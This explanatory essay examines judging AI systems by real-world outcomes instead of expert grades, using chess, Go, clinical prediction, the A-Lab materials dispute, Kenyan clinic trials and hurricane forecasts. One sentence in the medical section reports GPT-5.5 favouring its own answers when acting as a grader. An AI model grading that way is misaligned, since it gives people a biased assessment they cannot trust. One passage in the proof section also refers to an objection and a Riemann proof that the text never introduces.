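# Judging superhuman AI by real-world results instead of expert opinion

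## When experts can no longer grade the work

Outcome-based evaluation judges an AI system by what happens in the world after it acts or predicts, such as whether a hurricane follows the forecast track, a patient recovers, or code keeps running. An outcome must be something people can record without grading the work. The usual alternative is expert judgment, in which qualified people inspect the work and say how good it is. Expert judgment is sound while the experts are better at the task than the system, but it becomes unreliable once the system is superhuman, meaning better at the task than the best human experts by a stated measure.

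### Chess and Go

Computer chess has already moved from being judged by experts to being judged by results. Manheim traces this change in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, starting in 1970, when the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but could not compete with grandmasters. Grandmasters could have graded its moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked programs in roughly the right order. By the late 1990s, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, this method was failing because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. About a decade later, the best engines were all stronger than any human, and a grandmaster's low grade was no longer evidence against a move.

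Developers now rank chess engines by playing them against each other. Stockfish's developers say version 18 is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. For Stockfish 19, they report a gain of up to 44 points of Elo, a rating that depends only on game results. A 44-point lead means an expected score of about 56 percent against the older version. A grandmaster who lost to both would have little chance of telling which was stronger.

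Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) measured how far top chess players are from being able to grade superhuman play in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They worked with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and searched its internal representations for ideas that human games lacked. They showed four grandmasters positions where the best move depended on those ideas and asked them to find it. The four matched AlphaZero's choice in 0, 33, 25 and 38 percent of positions. After studying AlphaZero's calculations for those positions, they matched it in 42, 58, 42 and 44 percent of new ones. Even then, one grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move in one position, a quiet pawn advance, and rejected it.

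These rates overstate the usual gap between the players and AlphaZero, since the researchers picked positions where AlphaZero departs from human habits. The samples were also small. Each player saw twelve or sixteen positions per stage, so the rise from 38 to 44 percent came from one extra position. Still, the improvement suggests that experts can recover some of their ability to grade when they are shown a system's reasoning. But the study counted a move as correct if AlphaZero played it, and the only reason to trust AlphaZero's moves was its record of winning.

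The best-known case is a five-game match of the board game Go in March 2016 between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for the move by Lee that turned the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost.

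However, winning a game does not show that every move in it was good. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes another early AlphaGo move, this time in the fifth game, that had looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game too, after 280 moves, but the win did not settle whether the move was a mistake. Results over many games measure a player's strength, but they are much weaker evidence about any one decision.

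### Current systems

Experts now mark right answers wrong in some parts of science as well. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics from specialists who had already worked out the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search, solved 49. Its score was lower at first, but when the organisers took the extra "errors" back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every one of these cases. The scoring could be corrected because anyone competent can redo a calculation. However, the specialists rechecked their solutions only where Astra's answers differed, so a mistake common to both could have gone unnoticed.

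GPT-6 Astra is far from superhuman at running a whole research project. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), human annotators reviewed 168 of its attempts at end-to-end physics research and easily found failures. Few were physics errors such as wrong calculations. More often, the model missed key literature, could not explain why its project was worth doing, or lacked physical intuition. Experts can still grade this kind of work, even if the same model exceeds their ability on other tasks.

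### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists were having a version of this dispute by 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared two ways of predicting what a person will do: clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts of the case mentally, and statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines them.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison between informal and formal prediction back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors favoured each of 3,000 parolees. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at identifying the men who would succeed on parole and much worse at identifying those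 who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades using test scores, personality inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude test and the high school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

About 20 such studies existed by 1954, and the formula did at least as well in every one. (Meehl had scored one for the clinicians, but a later correction made it a tie.) Grove and colleagues later gathered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a study for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, for instance 60 percent correct against 50. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly equal and 8 favoured the clinicians. The full analysis in 2000 has almost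 the same split. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that a separate review of 48 predictions in 2006 found 52 percent for statistics, 38 percent equal and 10 percent for the clinicians. In most of Grove's studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. Professional experience made little difference to the results.

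This finding was possible only because the formula and the clinicians were both graded against outcomes. If the clinicians' opinions had been the answer key, the formula could at best have tied with them, and every case where it was right and they were wrong would have counted as the formula's error.

Recht has a reservation about what the contest proves, because it scores each prediction against what happened and then averages the scores over everyone. If the future resembles the past, the best way to get a good average is to find people with the same recorded facts and predict whatever happened to most of them, which is what a statistical formula does. Meehl himself gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten but has just broken a leg, which a clinician would notice and a formula would miss. His answer was that clinicians who notice such things should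 then have better averages, and in the studies they rarely do.

That answer seems right, but only for questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. Meehl thought clinical expertise was essential for open-ended questions. Much of what people now ask of AI systems is open-ended, and for such work somebody must first decide which later event will count as the result.

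### The case for keeping the experts

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that expert judgment is irreplaceable in evaluating AI. Most of them work at Forum AI, which turns the standards of expert panels into automated graders, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, they say that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. It tends to fail without those conditions, as in long-range political prediction. They read Meehl's results as a reason to turn expertise into explicit procedures rather than to drop it.

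Feedback, though, largely means seeing how earlier judgments turned out, so on this account experts' authority comes from outcomes in the first place. A grandmaster learns to judge moves from thousands of games between humans, and has had little practice on moves that no human plays. A second problem is that Goldfarb and colleagues test their graders by agreement with expert consensus, so a grader would lose marks for being right where the consensus was wrong. Their argument is strongest on the subject of their trial run, the neutrality and sourcing of AI answers about the news, because it is hard to name a later event that would show whether an answer had been neutral.

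### Six conditions

For outcomes to replace expert judgment, six things must hold:

1. People who could not have graded the work can recognise the result as good or bad.
2. The result arrives in time to affect decisions about the system.
3. There are enough results to tell skill from luck.
4. Evaluators can trace the results to the system.
5. The measure stays tied to the goal when developers select or train systems on it.
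6. Bad results are common enough to count and mild enough to survive.

Chess meets all six conditions, which is why switching from expert opinion to results caused so little trouble there. Few other kinds of work come close to meeting them all. A beginner can recognise checkmate. A game ends within hours, engines can play thousands of them, and nobody else chooses an engine's moves. Winning is the goal itself, so training an engine to win cannot lead it away from the goal, and a lost game harms no one.

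The third condition is usually checked with a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance alone could have moved a result. The method for calculating a 95 percent interval would, over many repetitions, capture the true value about 95 times in 100. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, or 98 percent. If the problems were a random draw from a larger stock of similar ones, its interval would run from about 89 to almost 100 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the same problems, and its interval runs from about 81 to 98 percent. The two intervals overlap a good deal, and a single run of 50 problems is not enough to show which model is better.

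### Ability that nobody notices

Manheim worries about fields that have neither competition, as chess does, nor a way to check answers, as mathematics does with proofs. In those fields, Manheim argues, AI systems may surpass the best humans without anyone noticing, because the tests use human answers as the standard. The main example is a system that finds cancers on scans before any human can see them.

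Suppose that 1,000 scans contain 30 cancers and that radiologists can see only 20 of them. The radiologists would label the other ten patients healthy, so a system that flags all 30 would be marked down for ten false alarms, while a weaker system that flags only the visible 20 would get a perfect score. The ranking would reverse if someone checked the patients' records a year or more later and found that the ten had developed cancers that doctors could diagnose. Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would check. That is a guess about how hospitals behave, and a hospital that routinely matched old scans to later diagnoses would prove it wrong.

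Treatment recommendations are harder to judge by results, because doctors will refuse to give a drug they believe is wrong for the patient, and then there is no outcome to check. Evaluators can still use partial tests. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposes looking for contradictions among a system's answers, though a consistent system can still be wrong.

The direct remedy is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign some patients to the system's recommendation and the rest to ordinary care, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the treatment. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the reason. The researchers do not need to understand why the recommendation works, but they do need doctors who will let their patients take part, and a doctor who thinks the advice is dangerous will decline. Experts therefore still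 decide which recommendations get a trial, and those furthest from current practice will be the hardest to test.

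## What counts as a result, and how much judgment remains in it

To replace expert judgment, a result must first be one that non-experts can recognise. Few results are as clear as checkmate, and in most other work somebody has to interpret what happened. The amount of interpretation needed varies widely, and the table puts five kinds of result in rough order, from least to most.

| Result | What people can record | What people still have to judge |
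|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof | Whether the checking program accepts it | Whether the formal statement says what mathematicians meant |
| A physical measurement | The instrument's reading | What the reading implies |
| A patient's survival | Whether the patient is alive on a given date | Which date to use, and how to count survival in poor health |
| A firm's profit | The figure in the accounts | Which costs and harms belong in the figure |
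| A better-run society | Statistics such as incomes, crime and life expectancy | Which of them matter, and how much |

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. If an AI system proved a famous conjecture this way in ten million lines, someone reading a line a second without a break would need almost four months to finish the proof.

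A checking program would accept or reject the proof, and anyone who doubted the verdict could run a separate checker on the same file.

Even software-checked proofs require some human judgment. A proof can be valid at every step and still prove something other than the intended conjecture, so a person has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. But the statement is far shorter than the proof, and a mathematician who could never have found the proof can read the statement. People also have to trust the checking software, so independent checks matter.

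Their objection does not cast doubt on the Riemann proof, but it limits what the proof is evidence of. A computer can confirm that the hypothesis is true while mathematicians remain unsure why. Understanding may lead to results later, for instance if people use the proof's ideas to settle other problems. Until then, only mathematicians can judge whether a proof explains anything, and this is harder for longer proofs.

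### The dispute over the A-Lab

Laboratory experiments have no equivalent of a proof checker, and it can take an expert to judge whether an experiment has succeeded. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was the subject of a two-year argument over whether its experiments had succeeded. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described 17 days in which the A-Lab ran experiments on its own. According to Chemistry World (2024), the paper reported 41 new inorganic compounds from 58 attempts, a success rate of 71 percent.

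The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed ways to make each target. Robots then mixed and heated the powders and measured the product by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that is evidence of how the atoms are arranged. Other models used the pattern to estimate how much of the product was the target compound. An estimate above 50 percent counted as a success, and below that the system tried another recipe.

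Soon after the paper came out, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, said on social media that the analysis had serious problems. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then led a full reanalysis, published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The team examined 36 compounds that the A-Lab researchers had classed as full successes, including two that had needed human help. They found faults in the analysis of 35 and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials.

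In 18 of the 36 cases, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern too badly to prove anything. Three compounds were already in the standard database of known crystals. The most common fault, in 24 cases, concerned disorder. In many real crystals, two elements share the same places at random, but the Materials Project gives every atom in a predicted crystal a fixed place in a repeating arrangement. Often the A-Lab's target was an ordered version of a crystal that chemists already knew in its disordered form, and the X-ray pattern contained no evidence of the order.

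One such target was an oxide of tin, antimony and lead. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the orderly and random versions should give nearly identical patterns. A magnesium nickel oxide was easier to check, because the orderly version should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and the measured pattern had none.

Leeman and colleagues based their conclusions on patterns digitised from published plots, which are poorer data than the original measurements, and they do not present their own interpretations as definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab team's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 and, Chemistry World reports, posted further data supporting the compounds. He granted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

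In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026 (date from Dairaghi, 2026, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers checked the new analysis. The paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel", and its text counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version.

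That rule settles much of the argument by definition, because the critics' most common complaint was that the A-Lab had made the disordered version. The laboratory probably did usually make roughly what it was aiming for, but its claim to have discovered dozens of materials did not hold up. Szymanski and colleagues report that in all 36 cases, they could fit the pattern well only by including the target, though they add that many samples contained prominent by-products.

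Both sides were interpreting the same X-ray patterns, and a non-chemist could not have said who was right, so this physical measurement needed more expert interpretation than a patient's survival would. The critics could find the errors because they were better at reading the patterns than the A-Lab, whose analysis Palgrave described as "completely novice human level". Dairaghi reports that the group now has an expert review ambiguous patterns. Neither outside criticism nor expert review would be dependable if the system could read diffraction patterns better than any chemist.

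More people could recognise a result that came from using the material, such as how much charge a battery made with it holds. The A-Lab makes several grams of each powder, which is enough to test in devices. However, such a test measures whether a material is useful, and a new material may not be.

### Physicians' grades and patients' recoveries

In medicine, researchers can have physicians grade a visit and then ask the patient what happened next. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did both at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care there. The study tested AI Consult, an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal.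 Officers must read a red warning before they continue, but they make every decision themselves. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. In the main seven-week period, they found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

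Penda also called patients eight days after their visits. In the group with the assistant, 3.8 percent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60 percent of patients had no recorded answer, so the researchers treated this comparison as exploratory.

The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57 percent of the clinics' visits without the assistant, yet roughly 96 percent of the patients who answered were feeling better a week later. One likely reason for the gap is that many illnesses seen in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does, which makes feeling better a weak test of treatment. Another is that many of the errors were departures from good practice that seldom hurt anyone. Some errors may also cause harm only long after that first week.

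The grades are also limited because the physicians saw only the written record. The assistant prompted clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and its largest effect was a 32 percent reduction in history-taking errors. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore reflect more complete notes.

The physicians also often disagreed with each other. In 1,387 cases, two of them graded the same visit. Korom and colleagues measured how well the pairs agreed on whether there had been an error, and found kappa values from 0.22 to 0.29. Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Random disagreement like this does not bias the comparison between the two groups, because it largely averages out over thousands of visits. But it makes one physician's grade poor evidence about any one visit.

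A second trial at Penda could better measure what happened to patients because it lost track of only about 1 percent of them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis.

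Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0 percent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Expert reviewers still rated the assisted clinicians' work more highly, as they had in the earlier study. By their judgment, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74 percent higher with the assistant.

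These results make a large short-term benefit to patients unlikely but do not rule out a modest one. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the red-alert cases that experts reviewed, which may have limited the effect. The two studies do not support treating better grades as proof of better health.

Treatment failure also depended on expert judgment. Two members of a panel of six family physicians reviewed each reported event, without knowing which group the patient was in, and decided whether it counted. Deaths and hospital admissions need less interpretation, but there were only 31 among the patients in the analysis. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still an open question which main outcome is right for a general-purpose tool in clinics that treat almost everything.

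Specialists disagree about newer systems as well. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare pairs of AI answers to questions in their own specialties. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians, to three leading general-purpose models. When two physicians judged the same pair of answers, they agreed about 75 percent of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities they rated, and 0.09 for how easily a reader could verify the answer.

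Length seems to have affected the ratings, since every system came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. AI models that judged the same answers mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 notably favored its own answers. The physicians may well have been the better judges, but the study has no patient outcomes to confirm it.

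### The case for real treatment outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI should learn from and be tested on what actually happened to patients after treatment. Physicians spend years of residency watching how treatments turn out, whereas language models learn about treatment mainly from publications, guidelines and exam questions. Among the general medical models they surveyed, only small ones trained on health records had learned from data that paired treatments with later outcomes.

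Testing has the same gap. Kaul and Khurshid started from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and examined the 789 that dealt at least nominally with treatment. In 702 of these (89 percent), the correct answer came from guidelines or human opinion. They found only 16 evaluations in the whole review that were about treatment, used real outcomes and could serve as reusable benchmarks.

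Kaul and Khurshid use HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, to show why a grader can agree with clinicians and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 grades the answers in HealthBench, and OpenAI reported that it agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid took 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. The clinicians disagreed in about a quarter of the cases, and all three graders agreed in 66 percent.

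Suppose GPT-4.1 and the clinicians were right whenever all three agreed. The data would then fit two possibilities equally well. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in every other case, it was 66 percent accurate and the clinicians about 88 percent. If it was right in every other case, it was 100 percent accurate and the clinicians about 79 percent.

Physicians may also grade by stricter rules than they follow in practice. In a related benchmark that clinicians wrote, about 86 percent of the criteria on clinical facts and decisions came directly from a guideline or similar document. Large studies find that actual care follows guidelines only 55 to 60 percent of the time. The two figures measure different things, and some departures from guidelines are mistakes, but the gap suggests that experts may rely on guidelines when they grade and leave out what they know from practice.

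One published case involves an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. Her physician realised that one of her drugs was causing the swelling, and that a second drug, which she took to relieve it, was worsening her potassium deficiency. The physician stopped the first drug and reduced the second, and the treatment worked. OpenEvidence, working from guidelines, recommended a higher dose of the second drug. This is only one case, and nobody knows how she would have done on OpenEvidence's plan, but it shows how an answer can follow the guidelines and still miss the cause of the problem.

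Kaul and Khurshid also answer several objections. On privacy, they point out that medical models already train on sensitive records, and that researchers can estimate treatment effects for groups without exposing individuals. They concede that most medical databases are not ready for large-scale training and that published text still makes up most of the available material, so they propose a gradual shift over several years. They answer the worry that simpler tasks such as note-taking would lose attention by arguing that a better understanding of treatment should help with those tasks too.

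Another objection is that many randomised trials are themselves flawed because they are small or exclude typical patients. The reply is that these features are on record, so evaluators can correct for them. That seems fair for flaws visible in a trial's design, but evaluators can't correct for flaws that nobody has noticed.

The most practical objection is that no hospital will use an AI system that departs from guidelines and clinical consensus. Kaul and Khurshid reply that medical evidence is full of uncertainty and that AI should help to resolve it. This is a good reason to want better tests, but hospitals would still not know what to do today with advice that contradicts the guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid's main proposed test partly avoids this problem because systems predict the results of finished trials, which puts no patient at risk. They acknowledge the danger that those results may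 have been in the system's training data.

Google has not switched from expert opinion to real-world results in evaluating health AI. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026), written mostly by Google employees, sets out a framework that still treats human judgment as the ground truth for all three of its methods. Monitoring would include health outcomes "ideally, and in the long term". The paper describes two difficulties: a general-purpose model has far too many uses to test one at a time, and the relevant data is held separately by different organisations. Even Kaul and Khurshid accept that people are the final judges of some qualities, such as empathy.

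### Choosing which outcome matters

If medical AI were judged by real outcomes, somebody would still have to choose which outcomes count. An AI system for colonoscopy could find more polyps than any doctor and still not be the best one for patients, because some polyps grow too slowly to matter within a person's lifetime and the procedure can perforate the bowel. A trial could count the cancer deaths prevented and the bowels perforated, but people would still have to decide how many perforations are acceptable to prevent one death.

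The second Penda trial left a similar choice about which result to count. The assistant improved clinicians' notes without a detectable effect on treatment failure. Antibiotic spending also fell by about 15 cents per patient, against a cost of 4 cents for running the model. The University of Birmingham's headline was *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, while the conclusion in the published abstract was that the assistant did not reduce treatment failure. Both are accurate. A clinic short of money might care most about the savings, and a patient would probably care most about getting well.

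Whether people judge a society to be better run depends almost entirely on which results they choose to count as improvements. Suppose a government followed an AI system's advice, and average incomes and inequality both rose. Statisticians could measure both changes, but citizens who accepted the figures could still disagree about whether the country was better run.

People can decide which outcomes they prefer without being skilled at the system's task, so they can still do this when the system is superhuman. A patient who could not choose between two cancer drugs can say whether six more months of life would be worth constant nausea. Trials can estimate how long patients live on each drug and how much nausea it causes, but the patient still has to judge whether the extra time is worth the nausea.

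## Scoring forecasts against what happened: hurricanes and world events

Hurricane forecasting needs much less of this kind of judgment. A forecast gives a storm's position at a particular time, and a few days later anyone can measure how far the storm was from that position. Hurricane forecasting is also the clearest case of an AI system beating experts when scored against outcomes, and the experts' own organisation published the scores.

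### How the National Hurricane Center keeps score

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical cyclone (a hurricane or a weaker storm of the same type) in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the Center compares every forecast with the "best track", a record of each storm's position and strength that specialists compile once the storm is over (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, *Forecast Verification Report*, 2026). The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position.

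Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill, which compares the forecast's error with that of a simple baseline. For track, the baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that extends the storm's current motion using the behaviour of past storms and has no information about the current atmosphere. The formula is:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

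A perfect forecast scores 100, and one that only matches the baseline scores 0. In the Atlantic in 2025, official 48-hour forecasts were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km), and the baseline, CLIPER5, was off by 190.6. The skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72 percent.

Forecasts can have larger errors than in earlier years and still show more skill, as they did for Atlantic wind speeds in 2025. The average error five days ahead was 20.4 knots, about 50 percent larger than in the previous five years. But the baseline's error almost doubled, so skill rose from 32 to 46 percent. The storms were unusually hard to predict, with 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. The Center missed a government target of 10 knots for the 48-hour error, mainly because of those episodes.

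When the Center compares forecasters with models, it counts only the occasions on which all of them made a forecast, so that it scores them all on the same storms. It also uses versions of the models that forecasters could have received in time. If a model's latest run finishes too late, the Center takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position.

### The 2025 season

The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Mean track errors ranged from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours, and were below the five-year average at every lead time. The forecasters did better than almost every model, including the usually reliable "consensus" models that combine several others. The exception was the ensemble mean from Google DeepMind, which averages many runs of a single AI model.

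| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official error | Atlantic: DeepMind error | Eastern Pacific: official error | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The table gives mean track errors in nautical miles on the shared occasions, so the official figures differ a little from those for the whole season. Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. This understates the difference, since the model's errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller from 24 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters had one of their best seasons on record, and DeepMind still beat them by 6 percent at 48 hours and 27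 percent at 96.

Public accounts both understate and overstate how well DeepMind did against the official forecast. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett calls the official forecast the most skilful, "surpassing any individual model forecast". But in 2025 DeepMind had the smaller track error in 13 of the 16 combinations of ocean and lead time. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* says DeepMind beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times. The official tables show it ahead at three of eight lead times in the Atlantic, by less than a knot each time, and at none in the eastern Pacific.

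The effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts, because successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same errors. The Atlantic comparison covers 193 forecasts at 12 hours and only 59 at 120 hours, from about eleven storms. One storm can also shift a season's average. According to Local 10, Hurricane Melissa alone raised the four-to-seven-day Atlantic errors of the GFS, the main American physics-based model, by roughly 20 to 30 percent.

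### A design that experts had reason to doubt

Conventional weather models start from current conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. DeepMind's WeatherNext model also starts from current conditions, but it predicts what comes next from patterns in past weather. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the hurricane version was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. This version can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

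Many meteorologists believed that predicting a hurricane's strength required a detailed simulation of its core. WeatherNext uses data on a 28-kilometre grid, which is far too coarse for such a simulation, and DeepMind's researchers say they do not fully understand why it works so well. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says this makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable" because they like to know why an answer is right (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

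Experts asked to grade DeepMind's design would probably have expected good track forecasts and poor wind forecasts. A different AI model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, did fit that pattern. In 2025 its track errors were lower than the official forecast's, but its intensity forecasts were no better than the no-skill baseline. Local 10 attributes much of the difference between the two models to training data. The European model was trained on a reconstruction of past weather that makes hurricanes too weak, whereas DeepMind also used recorded storm strengths. This explanation is plausible, but scoring the forecasts against actual storms showed which model was better at intensity without it.

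Cangialosi and Martinez, who scored the forecasts, were not entirely independent of the model. They also co-authored Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the *Nature* paper that presents it. This overlap is less serious than it would be if they had graded the forecasts by opinion, because a track error is the distance between two recorded positions, which other researchers can recalculate.

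Researchers at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA tested FGN, a DeepMind model that uses the same method as WeatherNext, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*). FGN placed more probability near the storm's actual position for about 90 percent of 41 storms from 2025. However, it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble came closer to the reference data. The study did not compare FGN with human forecasters, but it supports the finding that DeepMind's advantage is mainly in predicting a storm's track.

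### The 2026 season

DeepMind led again on track forecasts in 2026. As of 6 September, its track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, by as much as 30 percent at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and a consensus model that corrects its members' biases did best. In mid-October, Lowry reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) that DeepMind still led on track in both oceans.

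These figures are preliminary and come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. The *Nature* paper also lists a James Franklin as a co-author. The Center did not publish its own report on 2025 until 30 March 2026, so its report on 2026 may be months away.

The scoring of hurricane forecasts will depend mostly on Pacific storms. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists 10 named storms and one hurricane, Isaias, in the Atlantic. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) lists 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific.

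Isaias hit Destin, Florida, in October. The physics-based models had favoured a landfall farther west, near Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, and their ensembles predicted it at least a day too late. DeepMind's forecast three days ahead got the time right to within a few hours and came closest to the location. Lowry took this comparison from HurriLab, a company founded by Hogsett, who had left the Center and is another co-author of the paper. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told Meszaros that the official forecast was still better than DeepMind's on the storm's strength.

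### Why hurricanes are a favourable case

Hurricane track forecasts come close to meeting all six conditions. Anyone who can read a map can recognise a bad forecast, and the storm's position is known within five days, though the best track takes longer. Each season yields hundreds of forecasts. Evaluators know which model made each forecast, and the forecasts do not affect the storm's course.

Testing a new model also puts nobody at extra risk, even if it misses every storm for a season, because it can run alongside the existing forecast without anyone acting on it. Few uses of AI allow this. An assistant that writes to customers or adjusts a drug dose must act before there is a result to score.

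### What track error leaves out

Experts still have some influence on the record used to score the forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues describe this record, the best track, as "subjectively smoothed". It leaves out brief wobbles and may place a strong hurricane five or ten miles from where its eye was known to be at that moment, so DeepMind's lead of less than one nautical mile at 12 hours in the Atlantic is too small to mean much. The model may also have learned the analysts' habits, since Alet and colleagues trained it on earlier best-track records from the same US agencies. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap of 21 miles at four days in the Pacific.

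Counting only the storms that every model predicted can also mislead. An anonymous referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the *Nature* paper warned that this method favours "cautious" systems, which miss many storms but do well on the few they predict. Chalumeau and colleagues have some evidence that the AI models did not get their lead this way. In 2025 their software found the real storm in 79 percent of FGN's runs, compared with 66 percent for the physics-based ensemble. They did not count false alarms, in which a model predicts a storm that never forms.

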